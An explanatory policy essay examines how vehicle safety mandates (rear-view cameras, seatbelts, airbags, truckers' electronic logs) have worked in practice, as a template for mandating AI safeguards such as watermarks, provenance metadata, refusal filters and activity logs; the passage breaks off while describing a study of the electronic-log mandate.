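# Government Mandates to Install Safety Technology as a Template for AI Safeguards

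## What does it mean to mandate a safety technology?

An equipment mandate is a legal duty to build, install or carry a particular safety device or function. Familiar examples from motor vehicles are seatbelts, airbags, recorders that store data from the seconds around a crash, electronic logs of truckers' hours, and soon automatic emergency braking. Such a mandate leaves a dangerous activity legal but changes the machine. This distinguishes it from a ban, a licence for the operator, and a liability rule that makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards.

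Governments have begun to mandate safety technology in artificial intelligence too. Several laws that took effect in 2026 require AI companies to build in particular safeguards, such as hidden marks in AI-generated images. Whether these laws will help depends partly on AI and partly on how well mandates work in general. The car industry offers decades of evidence on mandates.

### From statute to driveway

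A safety mandate involves six steps, and it can fail at any of them: the legal duty, the technical specification, a product that conforms to it, the condition of that product in use, the behaviour of the people who are supposed to use it, and the change in harm. The American rule on rear-view cameras is a convenient example to follow through all six, because the device is simple and the regulator published its calculations.

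Congress passed the Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007 to reduce backover crashes, in which a reversing vehicle hits someone outside it, often a small child. The act ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, to widen the view that drivers must have behind them. NHTSA issued its final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), in April 2014 and gave manufacturers until May 2018 to comply in full, so about a decade passed before the requirement applied to every new car. The rule did not cover older cars, and NHTSA expected the last cars without rearview cameras to leave the road only around 2054.

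The phrase "expand the required field of view" is too vague to build to, so NHTSA turned it into specific requirements. When the driver shifts into reverse, an image of a 10-by-20-foot zone directly behind the vehicle must appear within 2.0 seconds. The outside parts of the system must survive salt spray, humidity and sharp temperature changes, because NHTSA considered water, heat and corrosion the likely causes of failure. The agency also proposed a minimum screen brightness, but dropped it after manufacturers objected that many other things, such as contrast, affect the picture. It knew of no objective test of picture quality to use instead, and trusted that customers would notice a bad screen.

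Keeping rear cameras working has been harder than installing them. NHTSA put the cost of installation at $43 to $45 for a car that already had a suitable screen and $132 to $142 for one that did not. Automakers have recalled about 21 million cars over their rear cameras since 2018, including 5.84 million in 2025, according to the Bloomberg analysis of NHTSA data in Carscoops' *Backup Cameras Have Triggered 21 Million Recalls* (2026). Screens go blank, or show an old picture while the car is moving. The fault is usually in the computer, software or display rather than the camera itself, and the salt and humidity tests for outside parts do not cover those components.

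The two-second limit does apply to the software. S&P Global's *Tesla recalls nearly 219,000 vehicles in US* reports that in 2026 Tesla recalled nearly 219,000 cars whose camera image could take up to 11 seconds to appear, which breached the standard. The limit gave grounds for a recall after the cars were sold, but it did not keep the fault out of them.

Recall totals overstate the number of failed cameras because a recall covers every car that might have the fault. Carscoops puts the complaints to NHTSA at only about 2,000. But a faulty camera stays faulty until someone carries out the recall repair. Nearly 7 million vehicles on American roads had an open camera recall in May 2026, according to a CARFAX count published by Carrier Management (2026). In August, Stellantis recalled nearly 850,000 more (CBS News, *Stellantis recalls nearly 850,000 vehicles in U.S. over rearview camera issue*,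 2026).

Then the driver has to look at the screen and react. NHTSA tested this by asking people to reverse a car and putting an object with a picture of a child on it in their path, without warning. Without a camera, all 48 drivers in the earlier trials hit it, and so did 91 percent of 56 drivers in a later trial with a moving object. With a camera and a dashboard screen, between 58 and 69 percent still hit it. The agency combined its findings in one product:

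effectiveness = F_A × F_S × F_DR = 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.37 ≈ 0.33

F_A is the share of backover crashes that a driver with perfect reactions could avoid by using the camera, which NHTSA estimated from 50 investigated crashes. F_S is the chance that the system shows the person behind the car. F_DR is the share of drivers who then stop in time. (The 0.90 belongs to a wide 180-degree lens; a 130-degree lens gives 0.76, and 28 percent overall.)

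Because the terms are multiplied, the product is zero if any term is zero. Extra mirrors had a zero term, since no driver in 20 tests used them to avoid the obstacle. A law requiring those mirrors could have achieved perfect compliance and saved nobody. The middle term is also questionable. NHTSA set it at 100 percent, reasoning that a picture would appear because the rule required one. If one camera in ten were blank, effectiveness would drop to about 30 percent. This term leaves out what could be called compliance quality, which is how well a device that satisfies the rule on paper does its safety job in use.

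Rearview cameras have probably reduced harm, though the evidence is limited. Before the mandate took full effect, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared cars with and without optional cameras. IIHS's *Rearview cameras reduce police-reported backing crashes* (2016) found that cars with cameras had 16 percent fewer such crashes, and 40 percent fewer when the driver was 70 or over. But most of those crashes involved a vehicle backing into another vehicle rather than a child.

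A Houston trauma centre treated about 7.2 children under five a year for backover injuries before May 2018 and 2.7 a year afterwards, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2025). The fall is large, but the study covered only 71 patients at one hospital and had no comparison group. The drop in publicly reported deaths is also given as 78 percent in the press release but 60 percent in the abstract printed below it. The mandate can hardly explain the whole fall in injuries, since most new cars already had cameras by 2018 and many older cars on the road still had none.

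National estimates of deaths from backing vehicles are noisy. NHTSA's *Non-Traffic Surveillance* (2024), which covers crashes off public roads, including in driveways and car parks, estimates that backing vehicles killed 327 people outside the vehicle in 2017, then 192, 305, 256 and 234 in the next four years. Each recorded pedestrian or cyclist death in 2021 counts as about twelve in the estimate, so a few cases can change the total substantially. Injuries from backing vehicles fell by 46 percent between 2017 and 2021, while injuries from vehicles moving forward, which a rear camera cannot affect, fell by 26 percent. The difference is consistent with cameras preventing some injuries, but it doesn't show how much was due to the mandate, because some buyers would have had cameras anyway.

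### Design, performance and process

A legislature can mandate a safer product in three ways. A design standard specifies what the device must be or contain. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives the example of requiring a hazard warning sign in a certain colour scheme. A performance standard specifies the result that the device must achieve in a stated test. For example, the American rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision, requires that the car not touch the dummy vehicle or the dummy pedestrian on a test track. The maker decides when and how hard the car brakes.

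A process standard requires a firm to find and manage its own risks and show that it has done so. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* gives the example of a food processor, which may have to assess the safety risks in its operations and draw up plans to reduce them. *Management-Based Regulation* lists several names scholars use for this approach, including "enforced self-regulation" and "process-based" standards.

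Coglianese classifies such rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they target one contributor to the problem or the whole problem. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* uses the same two distinctions. Design standards require a means of addressing one contributor, while performance standards require an end for one contributor. Process standards require a means of addressing the whole problem. The fourth type, which requires an end for the whole problem, is a general duty to avoid accidents, with a penalty when they happen.

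American policy has favoured performance standards since the early 1990s, when a presidential order told federal agencies to specify objectives wherever feasible and let firms decide how to meet them. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* (2012) gives the usual reason, which is that this leaves firms room to innovate. The weakness is that a firm can pass the test for an output requirement on paper while evading the spirit of the rule, because nobody monitors how it met the requirement.

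In practice the categories overlap. NHTSA conceded in the camera rule that the extent to which a standard restricts design is "purely a matter of degree". The rule requires an image of the zone behind the car without specifying a camera, but NHTSA expected every maker to use video for the time being. The AEB rule openly combines two types, with an equipment requirement that the system operate for vehicles ahead at speeds up to 145 km/h and a no-contact test at speeds up to 100 km/h. Above 100 km/h the car must have working AEB, but no track test checks whether it stops in time.

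### Who checks, and what happens to cheats

In the United States, vehicle manufacturers self-certify, meaning they declare that their cars meet the standards and sell them without prior approval. NHTSA tests a selection afterwards, investigates defects, and can force a recall or impose a fine. The system therefore relies heavily on manufacturers disclosing defects quickly. In November 2024, Ford agreed to a penalty of up to $165 million, then the second-largest in NHTSA's history, for recalling cars with defective rear cameras too late and giving the agency inaccurate and incomplete information. The penalty consisted of $65 million to pay, $45 million to spend on complying with the law, and $55 million deferred (Fortune, 2024). NHTSA also placed Ford under an independent monitor and ordered it to review three years of past recalls.

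The European Union uses type approval. Before a manufacturer may sell a new model, a national authority must approve it based on tests of sample vehicles, and the approval is then valid across the Union. The manufacturer must also show that its factories keep producing what the authority approved. The main penalty is withdrawal of the approval, which stops sales, though authorities can also use recalls and fines. Testing before sale can miss violations. Volkswagen's diesel cars held European approvals for years even though their software ran the full emissions controls only when it detected a test.

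Under third-party certification, an independent body tests the product before anyone may sell or list it. Canada does this for electronic logging devices (ELDs), which use engine data to record a truck driver's hours. The United States lets ELD vendors certify their own devices and enter them on a public register. The sanction is removal from the register, after which trucking companies have to replace the device. This harms customers who bought a listed product in good faith as well as the vendor.

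### Spreading a technology, forcing one, and getting people to use it

Some mandates mostly spread technology the industry already sells. NHTSA projected that 73 percent of new vehicles would have rear cameras by 2018 without a mandate. It estimated that cameras in every vehicle on the road would save 58 to 69 lives a year, but credited the rule with only 13 to 15 of them. The rule would cost $546 million to $620 million a year, compared with $265 million to $396 million in measurable benefits. NHTSA issued it because Congress had ordered the agency to act, and because it thought the figures left out things that matter, such as the grief of a parent who has run over their own child. Mandates of this sort typically account for a small share of the technology's benefits, but they also carry little risk because the device already exists and people know roughly what it does.

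Other mandates force technology that is not ready. NHTSA (2024) acknowledged that the AEB rule does this when it answered the industry's petitions against it, citing its legal power to require "the development of new technology". The manufacturers' association pointed out that only one car in the agency's 2023 tests had avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and that even this car failed on some runs. NHTSA replied that one moderately priced car had come that far without being designed for the rule, and that the share of cars passing a 70 km/h test at IIHS had risen from 10 to 56 percent in a single model year. It gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. A regulator who forces technology is relying on it to keep improving, and the mandate can save far more than 13 lives a year or leave the industry with a standard it cannot meet.

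A duty to install a device also differs from a duty to use it. The camera rule requires manufacturers to install cameras but doesn't require drivers to look at the screen. Seatbelts needed separate laws to get people to wear them. ELD rules impose both duties, since trucks must carry the device and drivers must record their hours with it. Even so, the device records hours rather than fatigue, which is the hazard. As the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020), federal rules can limit how long a driver works but cannot make that driver sleep when off duty.

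### The AI safeguards

Four AI safeguards come up most often as candidates for a mandate. The first is a watermark, a signal hidden in AI-generated content that a matching detector can find. In a picture, it may be a pattern of changes too slight to see, and in text it may be a statistical tilt in the model's choice of words. Someone has to add the watermark when the model produces the content, so the duty could fall on the developer, the company that trains the model, or on the deployer, a business that runs the model in its own product.

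Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file that shows which program or camera made the file and, often, how it was later edited. The signature lets anyone check whether the record has been changed. Device makers and platforms also have a role. A device maker can build phones and cameras that sign each photograph as they take it, so that provenance metadata can authenticate real pictures as well as identify synthetic ones. A platform, a site where people post and share content, can keep the record when users upload a file and show it to viewers.

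A refusal filter makes an AI system decline certain requests or withhold certain outputs. Developers can train the model itself to decline. They can also add a classifier, a second model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. A deployer who rents access to someone else's model usually has little control over its basic training but can add a classifier.

An activity log records an AI system's inputs and outputs and, when the system acts on a user's behalf, the tools it used. It is the AI safeguard most similar to a trucker's electronic log. The developer can build the logging function, but the deployer usually has to turn it on and keep the records.

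The distinctions used for car safety mandates also apply to AI safeguards. A law that requires "a watermark" is a design standard. A law that requires the watermark to be detectable in a stated share of images after cropping and compression is a performance standard, and someone has to write the test. A law that requires the developer to assess the risk of deception and document its response is a process standard. As with cars, installing the technology doesn't ensure that anyone uses it, and a watermark doesn't help a viewer until someone runs the detector. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to bind only the company that adds the watermark or also the platform that could check for it.

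Assigning the duty is harder for open-weight AI models than for cars. A car leaves the factory with its camera installed, and few owners have any reason to remove it. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot control the copies. Whoever runs a copy may be both deployer and user, on a computer that no inspector will see.

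## Did mandated seatbelts and airbags save lives?

Seatbelts and airbags have saved many lives. The federal government began requiring carmakers to install seatbelts nearly two decades before states began requiring people to wear them, and most of the lives saved by American seatbelts were saved after the state laws began. Airbags have saved far fewer people than NHTSA first predicted, and to pass the test for early airbags, manufacturers built them forceful enough to kill children.

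### Belts that few people wore

From 1 January 1968, a federal standard required a lap belt at every seat in new passenger cars, and most also got shoulder belts at the outer front seats. The rule largely matched what the industry was already doing. According to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), NHTSA's review of its own evaluations, American manufacturers had put front lap belts in all their new cars by 1964 or 1965, after about half the states passed laws on belts or their anchor points.

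Few people wore seatbelts, so NHTSA put pressure on drivers to use them. From 1972, a warning sounded if someone in an outer front seat had not buckled the lap belt. In September 1973, the agency required an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The requirement lasted about fourteen months. Drivers hated it, and in October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The agency required a warning of four to eight seconds instead.

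The interlock rule also required a single three-point belt, with lap and shoulder straps on one buckle, and that requirement survived. When the straps were separate, only 15 to 25 percent of people who fastened the lap belt also fastened the shoulder strap. With the new belt, anyone who buckled up wore both.

In July 1984, NHTSA tried again to take the choice away from the occupant. It ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, which moved into place by themselves. The early figures for automatic belts looked excellent. In an NHTSA survey, 96 percent of drivers of the Toyota Cressida, which had motorised belts, wore them, at a time when 14 percent of drivers wore ordinary belts. Manufacturers went on to sell 31 million cars with automatic belts.

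But many of these belts had a buckle, and owners undid it. When IIHS checked 253 parked cars with automatic three-point belts in 1987, more than 99 percent of the belts were unbuckled, so they worked only as ordinary manual belts. Motorised belts stayed connected more often but held only the torso. Many people ignored the separate lap belt, and Kahane puts the reduction in deaths at 32 percent, compared with 45 percent for an ordinary three-point belt.

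Seatbelt use rose because states began requiring people to wear the belts that most cars already had. Under the 1984 rule, NHTSA would drop its requirement for automatic protection if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt-use laws, so manufacturers campaigned for them. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and by 1987, 29 states had such laws. Belt use tripled in three years.

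NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) gives the latest official rate, 91.3 percent. The earlier figures below come from Kahane. Those before 1994 cover drivers in 19 cities, while later ones cover front-seat occupants nationwide, so the two series are not exactly comparable.

| Year | Belt use | Law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 19% | Belts and a brief warning in new cars |
| 1982 | 11% | The same |
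| 1984 | 14% | First state use law, in December |
| 1987 | 42% | Use laws in 29 states |
| 1996 | 61% | Use laws in 49 states |
| 2012 | 86% | Police in 33 states can stop a car for an unworn belt alone |
| 2025 | 91.3% | Police in 35 states can do so |

Enforcement still makes a visible difference to seatbelt use. In 2025, the rate was 91.9 percent in states where police can stop a car solely because someone isn't wearing a seatbelt, and 88.7 percent in other states.

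### The same belt, eight times the benefit

A simple product captures most of this history:

share of deaths prevented = effectiveness × use

Effectiveness is how much wearing a seatbelt reduces a person's risk of death. NHTSA's official figure is 45 percent for the front seats of passenger cars. Use is the share of occupants who wear a seatbelt.

1982: 0.45 × 0.11 ≈ 0.05

2025: 0.45 × 0.913 ≈ 0.41

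Of every 100 front-seat occupants who would have died without belts, belts saved about 5 in 1982 and would save about 41 now. This calculation holds belt effectiveness constant, so the increase comes entirely from more people wearing them.

The 45 percent figure has solid support. Early studies compared belted and unbelted people in crashes, which overstated the benefit of belts because people who buckle up also tend to drive more carefully. NHTSA later studied crashes from 1977 to 1985 in which a car carried a driver and a front passenger and at least one of them died. Comparing two people in the same crash largely cancels out the effect of its severity. When neither wore a belt, 16,503 drivers and 16,786 passengers died, a ratio of 0.98. When only the driver wore one, 288 drivers and 589 passengers died, a ratio of 0.49. Combining such ratios gave a reduction in the risk of death of about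 48 percent, close to the 45 percent that NHTSA was already using.

Laws requiring belt use then biased the data by giving unbelted survivors a reason to tell the police that they had been wearing a belt. The apparent effectiveness of belts jumped above 60 percent in 1986, and NHTSA has had to correct for the exaggeration ever since.

A bigger problem with the product is that it assumes people who don't wear belts crash no more often, and no more severely, than people who do. If that were true, unbelted people would make up about 15 percent of front-seat deaths today. NHTSA's figure is 39.7 percent for daytime deaths in 2024, and the National Safety Council's is 48.4 percent for deaths at all hours.

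Estimated from the daytime figure, belt use among people in potentially fatal crashes was about 73 percent rather than 91, and belts prevented about a third of the deaths rather than 41 percent. The people who resist a safety device longest can be those who need it most. NHTSA estimated that belts saved 12,174 lives in 2012, when 86 percent of people wore them, and would have saved another 3,031 if everyone had.

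### How NHTSA counted 613,501 lives

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 through 2012. The estimate draws on federal records of every fatal crash since 1975 and NHTSA's evaluations of nearly every life-saving device in the cars involved. For each death, Kahane looks up the car's safety equipment and calculates how many people would have died in such crashes without it, removing the newest device first.

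Suppose that 381 belted drivers died in head-on collisions in cars from 1999. Airbags cut deaths among belted drivers in these crashes by 25.3 percent, three-point belts cut them by 42 percent, and steering columns that absorb energy cut them by 12.1 percent. Then:

without airbags: 381 / (1 − 0.253) ≈ 510

without belts either: 510 / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 879

without the steering column either: 879 / (1 − 0.121) ≈ 1,000

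The 381 recorded deaths therefore imply that the devices prevented 619 others. Removing the devices in a different order would change how many prevented deaths are credited to each one, but not the total.

The number of lives saved each year grew from 115 in 1960 to 4,835 in 1984, then more than doubled by 1988 as seat belt use laws spread. By 2012 it was 27,621, of which belts accounted for 15,485 and frontal airbags for 2,930. NHTSA's official figures for the two devices are lower because they count only the lives that would be lost if that one device were removed from an otherwise modern car. Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes roughly half of that decline, in proportional terms, to vehicle improvements and belt use, and the rest to other factors, including better roads, better medicine and an ageing population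 of drivers.

This estimate measures the effect of the technologies, not of the mandates. It includes belts that people bought before 1968, airbags manufacturers fitted ahead of the deadline, and improvements that no rule required. As with rear-view cameras, some of the benefit would have come without mandates. Nobody can say exactly how much, but the lap belts of 1964 suggest the share is substantial.

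Some required equipment, such as seat back locks, had no effect on deaths or injuries that NHTSA could measure. From 1968, the front seats of two-door cars had to have locks that kept the seat back from folding forward in a crash. The locks met the standard, which required them to withstand 20 times the weight of the seat back. But the standard took no account of an unbelted adult sitting behind, who weighs several times as much as the seat back. In sled tests at 26.5 mph, a rear-seat dummy broke the lock or tore out the whole front seat every time.

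### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

Kahane's method cannot show whether safer cars led to more crashes, because it starts from crashes that happened and estimates who would have survived them.

The economist Sam Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) gave the classic account of offsetting behaviour, in which a safety measure prompts people to take more risks, cancelling some of its benefit. In Peltzman's model, drivers trade safety against other things, chiefly getting there sooner. A seatbelt or padded dashboard makes a crash less harmful to the driver, who responds by driving faster or less carefully. The driver is better off overall because some of the extra safety has been exchanged for saved time. Pedestrians are worse off because they face more crashes and get no protection from the belt or padding.

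To test this, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the federal standards, using variables such as income, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers. He then used the model to predict deaths in later years and compared the predictions with the actual numbers. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the new devices, but Peltzman found no gap between predicted and actual deaths. The figures suggested that the devices had saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, so he concluded that the offset was virtually complete.

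In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls asking a research assistant to estimate the benefit of the regulation. The assistant couldn't find one, and they arrived at the change in driving only after further investigation. That order matters because a failure to find a benefit can mean either that drivers cancelled it out or that it was still too small to detect.

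The benefit was probably very small in 1972. Kahane's figures imply that deaths of car occupants that year would have been about 5 percent higher without safety technology, far short of 20 percent. Many cars on the road were older than the standards, and few people wore belts. National deaths changed by more than 5 percent for other reasons, falling 6 percent between 1969 and 1970 alone. A model would have to predict the death rate very precisely to detect a 5 percent effect, and Peltzman's was not that precise. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations and found them unstable and useless for prediction. It also objected that Peltzman had left out important factors and chosen some variables arbitrarily.

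Others repeated the analysis and got different results. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found that the standards had reduced deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger.

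Pedestrian deaths provide a sharper test of whether drivers offset the benefit of safety devices by driving more dangerously. If a device cuts an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by a fraction e, and drivers respond by having a fraction b more crashes, occupant deaths change by a factor of (1 − e)(1 + b) and pedestrian deaths by a factor of (1 + b). Full offsetting should therefore raise pedestrian deaths. Comparisons of regulated and unregulated cars in the late 1970s found that the regulated cars were in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. If e is 45 percent, a belted driver would need to have 82 percent more potentially fatal crashes to return to the old risk of dying.

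State laws requiring seatbelt use allow an even better test, because they raised belt use suddenly, at different times in different states, in cars that already had belts. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared changes in traffic deaths in every state with the changes in belt use that the laws produced. Higher belt use reduced total traffic deaths, and they found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. But the reduction was significantly smaller than NHTSA's estimates implied. One plausible reason is that people who start wearing belts because of a law are more careful than those who still refuse.

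An older comparison is more favorable to NHTSA. In 1984 the agency looked at 11 countries and Canadian provinces that had passed laws requiring seatbelt use, and the fall in deaths there suggested that belts were 47 percent effective when worn. The two results differ on the size of the benefit, but both rule out anything close to complete offsetting.

Peltzman was probably wrong about seatbelts, at least in his strong claim that riskier driving cancelled out the lives they saved. It is reasonable to think that safety devices can lead people to take more risks, and they may do so more when a device takes away something they badly want back. Truckers, for example, drove faster once electronic logs held them to their hours. A seatbelt takes a few seconds to fasten and is somewhat uncomfortable, and many drivers may hardly think about it once it is on.

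### Airbags built for the wrong passenger

NHTSA wanted airbags because people would not wear belts. In 1974 it predicted that airbags would cut an unbelted person's risk of death by 32 percent and save 9,000 lives a year. In 1977 it raised its estimate of the risk reduction to 40 percent. It reasoned that because airbags protected dummies in head-on crashes at 35 mph, they would prevent nearly all deaths in real frontal crashes up to that speed.

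NHTSA based its early forecasts for airbags on a test result that overstated how much they would help in real crashes. In 1984, two of the agency's analysts reviewed about 800 deaths individually and concluded that an airbag would probably have made no difference in about three-quarters of them, because people had hit the side of the car or gone out through a door or window, or the whole passenger compartment had collapsed. The agency halved its forecast of the reduction in deaths to 20 percent. The measured reduction on actual roads was about 12 percent for drivers. For someone already wearing a belt, an airbag raises the total reduction in risk from 45 percent to 51 percent. Airbags still save more than 2,000 lives a year.

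The test also shaped the bags, because the standard required the car to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. An unbelted man starts to fly forward about 50 milliseconds after the bumper hits, so the bag has to be full by then and stiff enough to stop him. Manufacturers met the test with bags that often burst out at 200 mph or more. Testing with an unbelted dummy made some sense in the early 1980s, when fewer than 20 percent of people wore belts.

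These airbags endangered anyone close to them as they inflated. Unbelted children slid forward when the driver braked, short drivers sat near the wheel, and babies in rear-facing seats had their heads beside the dashboard. For those babies, an airbag multiplied the risk of death in a head-on crash by about five and a half. Across all crashes, children up to 12 in the front passenger seat were 22 percent more likely to die with one of these airbags than without. By January 2009, NHTSA had confirmed that airbags had killed 191 children and 92 adult drivers in fairly slow crashes.

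Airbags saved far more lives than they took among adults as a group, but they did net harm to young children in the front seat. The standard specified a single test dummy, which gave manufacturers no reason to find out about the harm to children.

NHTSA changed course in stages. In 1995 it allowed a manual switch to turn off the passenger airbag in pickup trucks and other vehicles without a usable back seat. This left the decision to drivers, some of whom left the airbag on for children or off for adults. In a 2000 survey of pickups, the airbag was off for 86 percent of infants, only 30 percent of children aged 11 and 12, and 15 percent of adults between 20 and 59. Kahane estimates that by 2012 passenger airbags and switches in pickups had saved 453 adults, while 114 others had died because someone had left the airbag off.

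In March 1997 NHTSA relaxed the test. Manufacturers could now mount the dummy on a sled that slowed more gently than a car hitting a wall, and most responded by removing some of the propellant. Peak pressure fell by about 13 percent. From September 2003 NHTSA phased in a requirement for "advanced" airbags, which stay off or inflate gently when a small child is in the seat. Later evaluations found little or no change in how well airbags protected adults overall, so the extra force of the old bags seems to have added very little protection.

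### A defect in everybody's airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, a propellant that can break down after years of heat and humidity. When a degraded inflator fires, it can explode and throw pieces of metal at the driver or passenger. Takata supplied much of the world's car industry, so the defect affected vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Recalls covered about 67 million airbags in the United States alone, where ruptured inflators have killed more than two dozen people. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data, and went bankrupt.

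Kahane wrote in January 2015, when recalls of Takata's inflators were already under way, that airbags "seldom malfunction". That was statistically fair, since the deaths those inflators caused are few compared with the lives that airbags save every year. But a crash test on a new car cannot show how ten humid summers will affect the propellant. The mandate did not cause the defect, but it meant that buyers could not choose a new car without an airbag, and few of them could have known who made the inflator. When the law requires everyone to have a device that only a few firms make, one firm's mistake can affect almost everyone.

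### Back to the buzzer

The newest American belt rule addresses the same problem as in 1972, that people don't always buckle up. In 2012 Congress lifted its eight-second limit on buzzers, kept its ban on requiring interlocks, and ordered NHTSA to start work on reminders for the back seat. NHTSA issued the final rule in January 2025. If someone in an outer front seat is unbuckled when the car starts, a warning must sound for at least 30 seconds, followed by a second warning, unless the person buckles up or leaves the seat. For the back seat, the rule requires a display that shows the driver how many belts or which ones are in use, and a sound if someone unbuckles during the trip. NHTSA expects the rule to prevent more than 500 injuries and save about 50 lives a year once every car complies.

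The original deadlines for seat belt reminders were 1 September 2026 for the front seats and 1 September 2027 for the rear. In April 2026, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) moved both to 1 September 2028. Manufacturers had told the agency that they normally take 24 to 36 months to validate new software on one model, and that the rule gave them 15 months for all models. The new front-seat deadline was later than their trade association had requested, which was September 2027 or, failing that, a phase-in with half of all vehicles complying by then.

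NHTSA said that it could not quantify the costs or benefits of the delay, but its own forecast allows a rough estimate of the lives lost. If the rule saves 50 lives a year once the whole fleet complies, exempting one model year would result in about 50 more deaths over the life of those cars. A delay of two years for front seats and one year for back seats would mean between 50 and 100 more deaths, or fewer if many manufacturers comply early or if, as the industry warned, some cars could not have met the old dates.

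## Did electronic logs make trucking safer?

Electronic logs made American truckers obey the limits on their hours more often, but nobody has shown that they reduced crashes. The mandate changed drivers' habits most at small firms. In the best study of the mandate, those drivers got more tickets for speeding and other unsafe driving, and their crashes did not fall relative to those of large firms. Some devices on the government's register later turned out to help drivers cheat.

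### The clock and the comic book

American law has limited truckers' hours since the 1930s. When the mandate for electronic logging devices (ELDs) began, a driver hauling freight could drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty, and then had to take 10 hours off. Naps and long waits at warehouses normally counted toward the 14 hours. Drivers also had to take a half-hour break before driving past the eighth hour, and to stop driving after 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight. Taking 34 hours off reset the weekly count.

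Drivers had recorded their hours in pencil since 1938. IIHS first petitioned for automatic recorders more than 29 years before the government required them, according to IIHS's *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016). Paper logs were easy to falsify, because a driver could write down fewer hours or a later start, and some people called them "comic books". In surveys that the Congressional Research Service cites, between 40 and 75 percent of drivers admitted breaking the limits on hours, depending on how the survey defined a violation. Roadside inspectors between 2004 and 2009 found only 4 or 5 percent of drivers far enough over the limits to order them off the road. Both figures can be right, because a driver who cheats once a month will usually be legal on the day of an inspection, but inspectors were clearly missing many violations.

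Drivers exceeded the legal limits on driving hours mostly for money. Trucking companies, or carriers, typically pay long-haul drivers by the mile or by the load, so the simplest way to earn more is to drive longer. Some drivers also said they could not meet their dispatchers' schedules legally.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, first tried to require electronic recorders in 2010. A court threw out that rule in 2011, mainly because the agency had not addressed the risk that employers would use the recorders to harass drivers. Congress ordered a new rule in 2012. The final rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (Federal Register, 2015), took effect on 18 December 2017, and FMCSA began enforcing it strictly on 1 April 2018.

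An ELD connects to the truck's engine control module, often through the diagnostic port. It records driving time automatically, keeps the data for at least seven days, and transmits them to roadside inspectors. If the device works as the rule intends, a driver can no longer drive for 13 hours and log only 11.

Once the truck is parked, the record depends on the driver again. The engine data are the same whether the driver is asleep in the bunk or helping to load freight, so the driver has to enter the activity. Loading counts as work, but a driver who enters it as rest will appear fresher than they are and will have more of the weekly limit of 60 or 70 hours left for driving.

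An ELD also doesn't record what the driver did before getting into the truck. In June 2014 a truck in New Jersey hit the back of a limousine bus carrying the comedian Tracy Morgan, killing one passenger and seriously injuring four others. Before starting his shift, the truck driver had driven a private car for 12 hours from Georgia to Delaware, a trip an ELD would not have recorded. Fatigue also depends on the time of day, how much someone has slept over several days, and health. Sleep apnoea, which disrupts sleep by interrupting breathing, affects an estimated quarter or more of commercial drivers.

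### A small forecast

FMCSA predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. Crashes involving trucks killed 4,761 people in 2017, so the predicted reduction was about 0.5% of deaths. An effect that small would be impossible to detect in the national totals, because weather and the demand for freight change them by more than that.

FMCSA valued the avoided crashes at about $575 million a year and the savings on paperwork at $2.4 billion. By its own figures, most of the safety mandate's benefit came from no longer having to fill in and file paper logs.

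Even the small safety benefit rested on a chain of assumptions: that ELDs would make drivers keep to their hours, that drivers who kept to their hours would be less tired, and that less tired drivers would crash less. The size of that last effect depends on how many crashes fatigue causes, and a National Academies panel concluded that there was not enough information for a reliable estimate. One common estimate is that up to 20 percent of truck and bus crashes involve a tired driver, while figures in the research on the mandate run from 1.4 percent to just under 4 percent. There is no equivalent of a breathalyser for tiredness, and crash investigators are reluctant to list it as a factor because they may have to defend that judgement in court.

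### What happened when the clock became strict

Three researchers in supply chain management and economics, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, set out to test whether the mandate had worked. They had data on about four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from 1 January 2017 to 1 September 2018. (A crash is federally recordable if someone dies, if someone needs treatment away from the scene, or if a vehicle has to be towed.)

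A plain comparison of crashes before and after December 2017 would be unreliable, because so much else affects crashes. Instead, the researchers used the fact that many of the largest carriers had installed ELDs years earlier. The mandate barely changed anything for those firms, so they could serve as a control group for small carriers and owner-operators, who are drivers with their own trucks. The method is called difference-in-differences:

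effect = (change among small carriers) − (change among large carriers)

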